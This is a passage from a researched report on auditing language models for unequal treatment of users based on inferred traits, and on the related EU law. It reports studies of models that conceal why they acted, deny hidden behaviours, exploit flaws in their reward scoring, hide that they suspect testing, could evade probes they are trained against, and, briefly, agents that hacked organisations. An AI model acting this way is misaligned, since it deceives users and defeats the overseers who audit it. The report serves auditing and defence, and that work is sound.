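Asking a model to explain itself afterwards may not help either. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted thoughts into the reasoning of three models. For example, one thought was that the model should leave Einstein out of a list of great scientists because it hates humans. The models usually left him out. When asked why, they gave the inserted reason in only 1% to 18% of cases, depending on the model, and otherwise made up a more respectable one. With milder inserted reasons, the rate was 14% to 71%.

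Karvonen and Marks then removed the demographic signal from the activations of four open-weight models. They first found the direction in which activations differ, on average, between short artificial scenarios about Black and White people. The edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v is the list of activations, u is the direction for race (scaled to length 1), and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If Black people average 7 along this direction and White people average 3, the edit sets every applicant to 5. The researchers made the same change for gender, at every layer and every token.

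The edit reduced bias to below 2.5 points in every setting tested, and usually to below 1 point. In one of these settings, Mistral Small 24B had favoured Black applicants by 11 points before the edit. The edit did little damage to general ability in two of the models, but it lowered the smaller Gemma 3 model's score on a standard knowledge test by 3.7 points.

In the most informative experiment, the researchers took anonymous CVs that didn't state race and linked each applicant to either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. Models favoured the applicants from the Black colleges. A matched-prompt test can't show whether the cause was inferred race or the colleges themselves. But the edit, which the researchers had built from unrelated scenarios, removed most of the gap, so inferred race was probably the main cause. An auditor could use the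 same approach to check whether a model writes worse letters for people with imperfect English because it infers that they are immigrants.

Outside tests can also find biases that nobody was looking for. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. A language model reads about 30 applications, suggests attributes that might affect the decision, and writes versions of each application with and without them. The method keeps the attributes that change decisions significantly but rarely appear in the reasoning as a justification.

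On the CVs that Karvonen and Marks used, this method again found the race and gender biases, at about 3 to 5 points. It also found that one model, QwQ-32B, favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. When the researchers planted secret biases in a model's instructions, the method detected 85% of them. However, it can only find attributes that the first model suggests, and Arcuschin and colleagues caution that an attribute it finds may be a legitimate factor.

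### Knowledge that a model denies having

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to a hidden user profile. They trained versions of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, on 500 questions whose answers depend on the user's gender. One version always answered as if the user were a woman, and another as if the user were a man. Both also learned to deny knowing the user's gender. A smaller model then acted as the auditor and had to guess the user's gender.

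The best outside methods got the model to continue a text someone else had begun, instead of answering as the assistant. They revealed the user's gender more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Reading the activations also helped the auditor, but less, and some readings indicated both genders at once. The model can also refuse a direct question about the user's gender without using that information, so the activations may then reveal little. An auditor should therefore read them while the model gives advice that depends on the user's gender, not only while it denies having that information.

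Karvonen and colleagues later tested their activation oracle on this model and two others with different kinds of secret. It beat the earlier internal methods on all three and did at least as well as the best outside method on two. It used a single question, while earlier methods had needed up to four steps. But the results can be fragile. In a version trained on less varied data, changing the learning rate lowered accuracy on the user's gender from 91% to 65%.

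These experiments are also simpler than a real audit, because the model had learned one gender for all users during training. It didn't have to infer anything from what a particular person wrote.

### When the behaviour depends on the user

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared audit tools on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best outside tool, which has the model complete many different texts, raised this to 58.0%, and no internal tool did as well.

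In the most relevant of these behaviours, the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped to find it. With an outside tool that had the model write messages from imaginary users, the investigator found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Many of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic, which prompted the investigator to test how the model treated people from different companies.

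The internal tools may have failed because most of them read activations from 50 generic prompts. If none of the prompts appeared to come from an Anthropic researcher, nothing in them would have led the model to represent one. This seriously limits the search for targeted harm, because an auditor can read how a model represents a vulnerable user only in a conversation with such a user, real or simulated.

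Internal readings are more useful once an investigator has seen something odd. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its replies, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. Investigators that could read descriptions of the model's activations traced its odd behaviour to these flaws more often, even without access to the training data, but they did not find significantly more odd behaviours. In a typical successful run, the investigator first got the model to misbehave, then read the descriptions to find out why.

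The same descriptions can reveal whether a model suspects that it is being tested. This affects how far an auditor can trust an outside test, because a model that recognises a simulated lonely user might treat that user better than a real one. In 10 of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten evaluations, the model never mentioned any suspicion. The measure is useful for comparing tests but not for estimating how strongly the model suspects one. In one evaluation, it missed suspicions that the model had stated openly.

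### From a profile to misconduct

Suppose a decoder's output describes a user as lonely. That isn't evidence of manipulation, since a good counsellor would notice the same thing. Three links are needed to show that a latent profile led a model to mistreat someone:

1. **Representation:** the model's activations contain the attribute.
2. **Cause:** changing that representation changes the reply.
3. **Harm:** the change leaves the user worse off, or treats them unfairly.

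Karvonen and Marks have good evidence for the first two links in the case of hiring. The third is fairly easy to establish there, because an applicant's race shouldn't affect whether they get an interview. It is much harder to establish for loneliness, because a user's loneliness can be a good reason to answer differently.

An outside test can establish harm, the third link, without the first two. If lonely users get worse advice, the company should fix this whatever the cause. Evidence for the first two links helps the company choose a remedy and predict which other users the problem affects. None of the three links shows that the model intended anything.

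### An audit for a "lonely user" effect

Suppose an auditor suspects that an assistant discourages lonely people from seeing their friends. The audit could go as follows, with invented results.

1. **Define the harm.** Every test conversation ends with the same message, in which the user has been invited to dinner tomorrow and is thinking of cancelling. A reply counts as harmful if it encourages them to cancel without a good reason, or offers a chat with the assistant instead.
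2. **Vary the user.** The earlier messages suggest loneliness in several ways, some open and some subtle. Comparison conversations come from people with busy social lives and from people who are sad but not lonely.
3. **Compare the replies.** The assistant gives harmful replies to 12% of lonely users and 4% of sociable ones. About 180 replies per group would usually be enough to detect a difference this large.
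4. **Read the profile.** A probe for loneliness, trained on natural conversations and the model's revealed beliefs, separates the groups. It should also predict the model's beliefs better than a classifier that sees only the text.
5. **Edit the profile.** The auditor sets the loneliness signal to a neutral value. Harmful replies to lonely users fall to 5%, while the rate for sociable users stays at 4%. The gap has shrunk from 8 points to 1, so about seven-eighths of it depends on the edited signal. Random changes of the same size, and changes to the signal for sadness, should have much less effect.
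6. **Check the harm.** Clinicians who don't know which user or edit produced each reply judge whether it would leave the person worse off.

If the gap stayed at 8 points after the edit, the model might be reacting to the users' wording or to another attribute, but lonely users would still get worse advice. If the probe detected loneliness but the replies were equally good, there would be no misconduct to report.

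The edit could also make the replies worse, because a model that no longer detects loneliness might stop encouraging people to accept invitations. Erasing an attribute is therefore a sensible way to reduce racial bias in hiring, but it is risky when the attribute is loneliness. In this example, training the model to respond well to lonely users would probably be better.

There seems to be no published audit that joins all three links for a vulnerable user. Researchers have demonstrated most of the links individually, but on different models and for different attributes.

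### How internal evidence can mislead

A probe for loneliness won't reveal that a model exploits people whose favourite colour is red. Decoders that give open-ended descriptions of activations are more likely to reveal this, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that some information may be impossible to put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger.

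Decoders also fabricate answers, and Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracle doesn't indicate when it is guessing, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty. A second decoder, built from a different model, might catch errors that come from stereotypes shared by the first decoder and the model under study, but this hasn't worked well so far. In tests by Li and colleagues, a decoder built from another company's model answered at most 20% of questions correctly in any category, while one built from the model under study scored between 41% and 84%.

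*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes blind spots in oracles trained on models that each had a secret word. These oracles became worse at reporting the word than an oracle trained on the original model, apparently because the word had been present throughout their training. A decoder trained on the model behind a companion app whose users are nearly all lonely might similarly fail to mention loneliness. Auditors could reduce this risk by also using a decoder trained on an earlier version of the model.

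Even a correct reading is irrelevant if the model doesn't use the attribute, which is why the second link requires an edit. An edit often changes other attributes too, so an auditor should check what else the model now assumes about the user.

The last problem arises when a company trains its model against the monitor. Suppose the company penalises the model whenever a probe detects loneliness just before a manipulative reply. The model could avoid the penalty by manipulating lonely users less, or by representing loneliness in a way that the probe no longer detects. The probe would detect loneliness before fewer manipulative replies in either case.

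*AuditBench* gives some reason to worry about this. On the models trained most strongly against admitting their behaviour, the investigator did nearly 4 points worse on average with internal tools than with chat alone, even though the training hadn't targeted those tools. As a safeguard, an auditor could hold some probes and test conversations out of training and keep checking the model's replies from outside.

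### Access and privacy

Cywiński and colleagues point out that outside auditors can generally only send messages to unreleased models and read the replies. Karvonen and Marks faced a similar limit with released models. They found bias in Claude, Gemini and GPT models but could test their internal remedy only on models with downloadable weights. Some of the best outside methods also need special access, because they involve writing the beginning of the assistant's reply, which ordinary chat products don't allow.

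Without the weights, an independent auditor can establish harm but can't directly test the first two links. A company could run the auditor's tests itself, or let the auditor work on its computers without copying the model. If the company runs the tests, outsiders have to trust it to report unfavourable results. Testing an open model instead wouldn't show whether the company's model behaves the same way, since models often differ in how they treat the same group.

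Internal audits can also harm the people they are meant to protect. A company that ran a loneliness probe on every message and saved the results would turn a temporary latent profile into a stored one, with the same danger as Character.AI's risk scores. Saved activations would also be sensitive, since they can reveal much of a conversation.

The audit described above avoids most of this by using invented conversations. To find out how common the problem is among real users, the company could run the probe on a random sample of their conversations and keep only the totals. A rare harm would require a much larger sample, so the company would analyse more private conversations.

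The table compares the methods.

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, or reading its reasoning | Influences that the model mentions | Influences that it leaves out, as in the hiring decisions | Chat, plus the reasoning if the company shows it |
| Matched-prompt test | Different treatment for the cues tested | Untested cues, and often the cause | Chat |
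| Automated search for cues | Unexpected influences, such as speaking Spanish | Cues that the searching model doesn't suggest | Chat |
| Having the model continue a text | Knowledge or habits that it denies | How often they affect real users | Chat, sometimes with special features |
| Probe | Whether the model represents a chosen attribute | Other attributes, and whether the model uses this one | Activations |
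| Activation decoder | Unexpected attributes and possible explanations | Attributes in its blind spots; it may also invent some | Activations, and usually the weights to train it |
| Editing activations | Whether a represented attribute changes the reply | Whether the change is harmful | The running model's activations |
| Blind review of replies | Whether the difference harms the user | Why the model treats the user differently | Replies |

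## Showing users their profile and letting them correct it

Users could catch some unequal treatment themselves if they could see what a model has inferred about them. They know their own age and income, so they would notice a wrong guess and could correct it if they had the controls. Researchers have built prototypes that let users see and correct the latent profile. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude seem to offer such controls only for stored profiles.

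### TalkTuner

In 2023, the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a formal work event. According to *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025), it recommended a suit and addressed her as a man, then switched to addressing her as a woman when she suggested a dress. Viégas and her collaborator Martin Wattenberg wondered what else the model had inferred about her. Their group at Harvard built TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows users the model's profile of them and lets them correct it. It seems to be the first such dashboard tested on users.

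*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* describes a prototype that runs on Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open-weight model from 2023. After each message, probes estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A panel beside the chat shows the most likely value for each attribute, with a confidence percentage. Every attribute starts as "unknown". The user can pin a value at 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

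Pinning is a form of steering:

x′ = x + N × v,

where x is the model's activations, v the direction for the chosen value and N the strength of the push. The researchers set N to 8 and made this change in ten of the model's layers for every token of the reply. To test it, they steered answers in opposite directions, for example towards "male" and "female", and asked GPT-4 which answer was which.

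The probes that read an attribute most accurately were worse at changing it than a second set trained for control. GPT-4 told the two answers apart on 80% to 93% of questions when v came from the reading probes, and on 93% to 100% when it came from the control probes. The reading on the panel and the control next to it therefore use slightly different directions in the activations, so pinning "male" may not have quite the same effect as the model inferring that the user is a man.

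When the researchers asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they used the controls to set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. A travel agent might reasonably mention the cheaper flights first to someone on a tight budget, but shouldn't tell them that the others don't exist. A user who saw only the second answer would have no reason to doubt it.

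### How 19 people used it

The researchers asked 19 people to get help from the chatbot with a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Each person tried the chatbot on its own, with the panel, and with both the panel and the controls. After six turns, the panel was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. The researchers didn't ask participants about their income, so they couldn't check the panel's accuracy on it.

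The 78% is lower than the score of about 86% that a panel would have got by always showing "adult", "college" and "female". That score is high because all 19 participants had degrees and probably all were between 18 and 64, which TalkTuner treats as a single age group. Averaged over all turns, the readings were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%), but the sample is too small to put much weight on the gap.

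A reading can accurately show what the model inferred about a user even when that inference is wrong. When a chatbot kept recommending dresses to one man, the panel showed that the model had taken him for a woman. This explained the recommendations and showed him what to correct.

Nearly half the participants found biased answers by experimenting with the controls. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days when he set his status to low. Three people noticed more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. One woman who got better answers this way said she was sad that the setting didn't match who she was.

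These are anecdotes from people who knew which setting they had just changed. Pinning a value at 100% also affects the model more strongly than an ordinary inference does, and it may change other attributes too, as edits did in the work on Belief Self-Distillation. But the participants found problems the researchers hadn't thought to look for, including the shortened holiday.

Five participants described the panel as uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy, including the use of their profile for advertising. Even so, participants wanted to see the profile (an average rating of 6.1 on a seven-point scale) and to use the controls (6.0). One said she would rather see and adjust the profile than have it there but invisible.

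### Later prototypes

Some later work lets users set their preferences. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) compared a slider for setting a preference, such as cheap or expensive, with a chatbot that inferred the preference. Setting a preference avoids some of the discomfort, since "show me cheaper options" is easier to click than "lower class".

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), a study from MIT, shows users a chatbot's traits rather than what it has inferred about them. In the study, 80 people wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. About half then saw a chart of the traits that their instructions would produce, such as empathy or sycophancy. The researchers calculated these traits from the activations of a small Llama model.

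People misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse, generally expecting their chatbots to be more honest and less sycophantic than they turned out to be. But those who saw the chart didn't revise their instructions more often, build noticeably different chatbots or feel better able to predict unintended behaviour. They rated the chart as very helpful (6.0 out of 7), and at the end they trusted their chatbot slightly more than the control group did (5.6 against 5.1). The change in trust over the session didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the chart may not have caused that difference.

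*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a larger study by the same team, had better results. In it, 246 people talked to a chatbot for ten minutes and then rated it on six traits. Some saw no chart, others saw a fixed one, and others saw one that updated after every message and highlighted the biggest change. Either chart brought people's ratings closer to the model's internal scores by about a third of a standard deviation, and the updating chart did better than the fixed one. People without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, but no better at predicting it.

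The weakness of this test is that the "correct" answers came from the same scores that the chart displayed, so some people may have remembered what they saw. One participant ignored the live chart, read the replies and called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic". The chatbot's internal empathy score had been negative throughout, so the answer was scored as a large error. But if the replies really were kind, the error may have been in the chart.

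For a vulnerable user, a chart of the chatbot's behaviour may still be more useful than a profile. Karny and colleagues give the example of someone who writes that they have been feeling lonely and sees the chatbot's score for romantic behaviour rise. This person already knows they are lonely, so they would learn nothing new from a panel that read "lonely: 85%".

### What ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude let users see

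The big companies' controls cover memory, which is a stored profile. The assistant saves much of this profile without being asked. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 volunteers and found that only 4% came from an explicit request to remember or forget something. They identified these requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some that were worded differently.

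About half of the memories described the user's mind, such as a fear of failure over career decisions. GPT-4o, which sorted the memories, classed 7% as especially sensitive under European law, and 35% of the volunteers had health information in their stored memories. OpenAI's policy was not to store such details unless the user asked. Most memories (84%) were directly grounded in what the user had said, but the rest may have gone beyond it.

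The table compares the current controls.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can read | A summary, which may leave things out | A summary, officially for US adults on a paid plan | A list of every saved topic |
| How to correct it | Type a correction, or highlight the mistake | Edit the summary | Edit the topic, or tell Claude in a chat |
| How a reply shows that it used personal information | A list of sources, which may be incomplete | A label, which may be wrong | Links to earlier chats |
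| What can survive when the user deletes a chat | A separate saved memory | The same information in a connected app | Memories made from that chat |

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the summary can omit details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary", so users who read it can't be sure they've seen everything. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but doesn't delete the source. Even with memory off, OpenAI can still use limited context in rare, high-risk situations. This context presumably includes the safety summaries about self-harm.

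Google added a memory summary to Gemini in November 2026. In *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, Keverenge (2026) found it working on a free account outside the United States, so it may be available to more people than Google's stated limits suggest.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude lists everything it has saved, and users can open each topic to read it. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics. Users can allow it to, and then get a notice each time it saves one. Claude never saves some facts, including immigration status and criminal history, even if the user asks. But on paid plans Claude can search old chats, so it can use information that isn't in the list.

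### Why a deleted fact can come back

A deleted fact can persist simply because copies of it remain elsewhere. To remove a fact from ChatGPT, a user may have to delete the saved memory, the chat where the fact first came up and any file that mentions it, then disconnect any app that contains it. Google likewise tells Gemini users to delete the chats and disconnect the app, because Gemini can otherwise find the information again in whichever source remains.

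Even a thorough deletion doesn't stop the model from inferring the same thing again. Suppose a user deletes the memory "lives in France". The next time they mention the Eiffel Tower, the model can again guess that they live in France, and the assistant may save that guess if memory is still on.

A correction can work better than a deletion because it gives the model evidence against the guess. For example, "I live in Texas and was only visiting Paris" remains useful the next time Paris comes up. But a correction also requires the user to reveal more. If the model wrongly guesses that a user is Christian, the user can correct it only by telling the company something about their religion.

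Users could also change the evidence from which a model infers their profile. Dash and colleagues trained models to reword a user's messages before ChatGPT sees them, and more than 94% of the reworded messages no longer tied the user to the sensitive information. This suits questions whose answers don't depend on that information, but someone asking how much iron they need will get a worse answer if the rewording removes every hint of their sex.

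### Europe's rights over personal data

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to get a copy of their personal data and have mistakes in it corrected. In some circumstances, they can also have it erased or object to profiling. The volunteers in the memory study used their right to a copy to get their ChatGPT histories.

The regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which is broad enough to include guesses. Dash and colleagues report that 28% of the memories contained personal data, but they counted details such as names and economic circumstances. Under the regulation's definition, the share is probably close to 100%, because every memory relates to an account's owner.

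The EU's data protection authorities took the same view in their 2018 guidelines on profiling, which apply the rights of correction and erasure both to the data used to build a profile and to the profile itself. The EU's highest court has been less consistent. It held in *YS* (2014) that the legal analysis in an immigrant's file was not itself personal data, but in *Nowak* (2017) it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's script were. A 2022 ruling went further and gave the law's strongest protection to data from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation, such as their partner's name.

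Correcting a guess is harder than getting a copy of it. The 2018 guidelines give the example of a medical system that puts a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease. That label only describes a probability, so it isn't false just because the patient never develops the disease. The patient can still add a statement to the record. Similarly, a profile that lists a user as "70% likely to be a woman" isn't false when the user is a man.

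It is unclear how these rights apply to a latent profile. If the user is logged in, the activations relate to an identifiable person, so they may well count as personal data while they exist. But a company that discards them after each reply has nothing to hand over when a user requests their data. If the company ran a probe and saved the results, those would almost certainly count as personal data. The law therefore gives companies a reason not to probe for user profiles, much as California's chatbot law gives them a reason not to find out users' ages.

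Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a stronger protection in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). It would cover inferences that are invasive or could damage someone's reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the purpose, and whether the method is reliable. People could then challenge inferences they considered unreasonable.

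Requiring a company to show that an inferred trait is relevant to its model's advice would help in cases where a right to correction is useless. If a model gives someone a lower salary figure because it has correctly inferred their ethnicity, there is no mistake to correct, but the company couldn't show that ethnicity is relevant to the advice. It could easily show that a user's country is relevant to choosing a currency.

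The proposal has not been adopted, and it fits language models awkwardly. Wachter and Mittelstadt were thinking of companies that choose which inferences to make, such as a lender that estimates whether an applicant will repay. A chat model makes inferences that nobody chose or listed, so nobody can justify them in advance. A workable version might require companies to state which attributes are allowed to affect advice on pay or health, then test whether any other attributes affect it.

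### Objections to a profile dashboard

A percentage looks precise even when the probe that produced it isn't. The TalkTuner paper compares it to early fuel gauges, which fluctuated as the car moved but still showed whether there was petrol in the tank. The comparison is a little generous, because a driver eventually finds out whether the gauge was right, while a user who reads "upper class: 80%" may never learn whether the model assumed that. Garg showed that probes like TalkTuner's can also score highly because of obvious clues in artificial conversations.

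Showing more attributes would make it more likely that a profile contains a mistake. If each attribute had a 78% chance of being right and the errors were independent, 47% of users would see a fully correct profile with three attributes, but only 8% would with ten. Most people would have something to fix, and many wouldn't bother. TalkTuner's participants received $30 to try the panel, and one person in the MIT study ignored the chart despite being paid.

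Displaying a profile creates new privacy risks. It could reveal a teenager's inferred sexual orientation to a parent who glances at the screen. OpenAI has considered a smaller version of this problem, since it leaves the list of personal sources out of chats that users share by link. Like an internal audit, a display also makes a temporary latent profile readable, and the company might then keep it or use it for advertising.

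Letting users edit their profile can also weaken safety protections. A 14-year-old could set their age to "adult", and someone seeking help with a crime could set their intentions to "good". In the work on Belief Self-Distillation, a similar edit made a model refuse far fewer harmful requests. A company could let users correct their gender or education but not the attributes the model relies on for safety. That would make the dashboard less transparent about some of the most sensitive inferences.

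*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on how models work internally, suggests that dashboards could help users decide how far to trust a chatbot. But ten of TalkTuner's 19 participants linked their trust to whether the profile was correct, and a chatbot with a correct profile can still give bad advice. A dishonest shopping assistant could show customers an accurate age and gender while acting on a guess about how easily they give in to pressure. Weaver reports that participants in a 2025 Harvard workshop also feared that displays would simplify models in misleading ways and that malicious people would misuse them.

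Perhaps the most serious objection is that the work of correcting profiles falls on the people the model already serves worst. If the model misjudges women more often, women have to make more corrections. One TalkTuner participant pointed out that a poor person might find it unpleasant to mark themselves as poor, and the model might then suggest a shorter holiday with no direct flights. In these cases the company needs to change how the model treats the group, because a more accurate profile would only make the unequal treatment more consistent.

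Gemini has a simpler tool that avoids some of these problems, a button that regenerates a personalised reply without the personalisation. Users can compare the two replies without understanding probes, and if the personalised one is worse, they have something specific to complain about. But the button removes only stored information. The model still reads the current conversation, so if it infers from a user's writing that she is a woman, that inference can shape both replies.

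## What the law forbids and what evidence it can demand

Lawmakers wrote most rules on manipulation and discrimination with human sellers, employers and landlords in mind. A model can learn to exploit or disadvantage users without anyone intending it. Many of these rules still apply because they don't require intent, but harm and its cause can be hard to prove.

Suppose a companion chatbot, trained partly on user ratings, learns to flatter people who seem lonely. It tells them that their friends don't appreciate them, and some of them drop those friends and pay for more time with the chatbot. The table shows how the main laws would apply to this case, or to a similar one involving unequal advice.

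| Law | Who must prove what | Does intent matter? | What a reading of activations could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans on manipulation and exploitation | The regulator: the method, its effect on behaviour and likely significant harm | No | A link between inferred loneliness and flattery |
| EU code of practice | The company: that its model's risks are acceptable | No | Evidence for the risk assessment |
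| EU equality law | The user: facts that suggest discrimination, which the company must then rebut | No | Whether inferred ethnicity or sex caused the difference |
| US civil rights law | The user or the government: discrimination in an area the law covers | Often | The cause, but not what the company intended |
| US consumer law | The regulator: a misleading claim, or substantial injury | Usually not | Whether the product works as advertised |

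### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans AI systems that use certain techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explains each condition of the ban. The guidelines aren't binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

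The ban covers subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" and deceptive techniques. The European Commission includes manipulation that a system learned without anyone intending it, even though "purposefully" seems to exclude accidents. One of its examples is a system that games human feedback, as the models did in Williams and colleagues' simulation. Incidental manipulation is exempt if the company took appropriate precautions, but it would be hard to argue that flattery is incidental when it is concentrated on lonely users and earns higher ratings.

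**Distortion of behaviour.** The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Dropping a friend because of the flattery could meet this test, but merely enjoying it would not. Regulators normally consider the average member of the affected group. If the manipulation is highly personalised, they can consider specific individuals instead, which matters when an average would hide the effect.

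**Significant harm.** Regulators consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. One example in the guidelines is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. A companion app that merely uses human-like features to keep people engaged falls outside the ban if it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The flattering chatbot falls somewhere between these two examples. Harm can build up over time, according to the European Commission's *Recital 29*, but studies of chatbots and loneliness have found small effects with unclear causes. A regulator would therefore probably need evidence about the specific product.

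There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. Regulators ask whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. An experiment that edits the model's representation of the user's loneliness could show that the flattery depends on that representation, but not that the flattery caused anyone to lose a friend.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission wants regulators to interpret the ban narrowly because the penalties are so high. The ban has applied since February 2025, but apparently no published decision has applied it to a chatbot.

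EU consumer law may be easier to use if the flattery sells subscriptions, because it doesn't require proof of significant harm. A regulator only has to show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision to buy.

### Exploiting age, disability or poverty

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The regulator must still show distorted behaviour and likely significant harm, but not that the user's ability to make an informed decision was impaired.

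The guidelines exclude loneliness from this ban because anyone can experience it, though the first ban may still apply. A case would be stronger if the chatbot targeted teenagers, or people with a long-term mental illness that counts as a disability.

Money troubles are more clearly covered, since the guidelines mention extreme poverty, temporary unemployment and excessive debt. In Jiang and colleagues' voucher example, a customer stood to lose $270. That loss is probably too small by itself, but regulators can consider how many people a practice affects.

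An accidental bias against poor people doesn't automatically count as exploitation, but it should if the company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause significant harm, and doesn't correct it. An internal audit can therefore create legal risk for a company that ignores the results. Avoiding audits is also risky, because the company is expected to guard against foreseeable harm.

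### Moods inferred from text

The AI Act also restricts emotion recognition, but only when a system uses biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing. The European Commission gives analysing the tone of a written text as an example of what the definition excludes. The definition therefore covers a system that infers a user's sadness from their voice, but not one that infers it from the words of a typed message.

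The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition based on biometric data only in workplaces and educational institutions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Act's other rules on emotion recognition also cover only systems that use biometric data, so neither the ban nor those rules apply to a companion app that analyzes only the content of messages.

The ban on manipulation applies with or without biometric data. Under the guidelines, it is manipulation for a seller to secretly infer consumers' emotions in order to offer higher prices when they are most likely to buy. A chatbot that did this from text could break the law if the practice was likely to cause significant harm.

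### The code of practice on harmful manipulation

Companies can voluntarily use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to comply with the AI Act's rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. The Code's chairs assumed that these rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

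Companies that sign the code must assess harmful manipulation as one of four specified risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. It mentions personalised targeting that people can't reasonably detect.

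It isn't clear that this covers our chatbot. If 2% of a billion users were lonely enough to be targeted, that would be 20 million people, but a habit the model picked up in training may not be "strategic". The code also lists public mental health and discrimination among the risks companies should consider, so companies have other reasons to look for the problem.

Before release, signatories must give evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including its activations "as appropriate". These teams should normally include independent outsiders. After release, signatories must give some outside evaluators free access to the model and its written reasoning, but the code doesn't mention activations. Signatories must also report serious harm to someone's mental health within 15 days of learning that their model was involved, even if they only suspect with reasonable likelihood that it caused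 the harm.

A company's own threshold for manipulation may be too high to catch this kind of behaviour. Google DeepMind (2026) has added an exploratory threshold to its safety framework for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically, possibly causing severe harm. A model that flatters a small group without anyone misusing it could stay well below that threshold. Monitoring real use might reveal more. The Commission's AI Office discussed such monitoring with signatories in July 2026, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

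### What the Commission can request and test

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can request documents from providers. Under Article 92 of the Act, it can also evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk.

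*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access the European Commission can demand for an evaluation. This can include the model's weights, the same access the company's employees have, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model is running. That wording seems to cover reading activations and steering. The Commission can appoint independent experts and make the company switch off logging that would record what they examine.

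The company has safeguards too. The Commission must limit its demands to what suits the evaluation, protect business secrets and give the company at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before fining it. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before opening formal proceedings.

These powers apply to general-purpose models, while national regulators enforce the bans on manipulation and exploitation. The AI Office can also supervise products such as ChatGPT, where the same company made both the product and the underlying model. If a companion app uses another company's model, a national regulator may need the AI Office's help to get information about that model.

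The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their agents hacked other organisations, because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on a Euronews report. This was the first known use of the new powers, and it did not concern manipulation. The questions covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. In early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

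*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One argument against coverage is that the Act exempts research and testing before release. That exemption wouldn't protect a chatbot already on the market.

### When a chatbot gives worse advice

Much of discrimination law concerns decisions, such as whom to hire or who gets a loan. A chatbot that suggests a lower salary to a Black user does not make such a decision, and the user can still ask for more.

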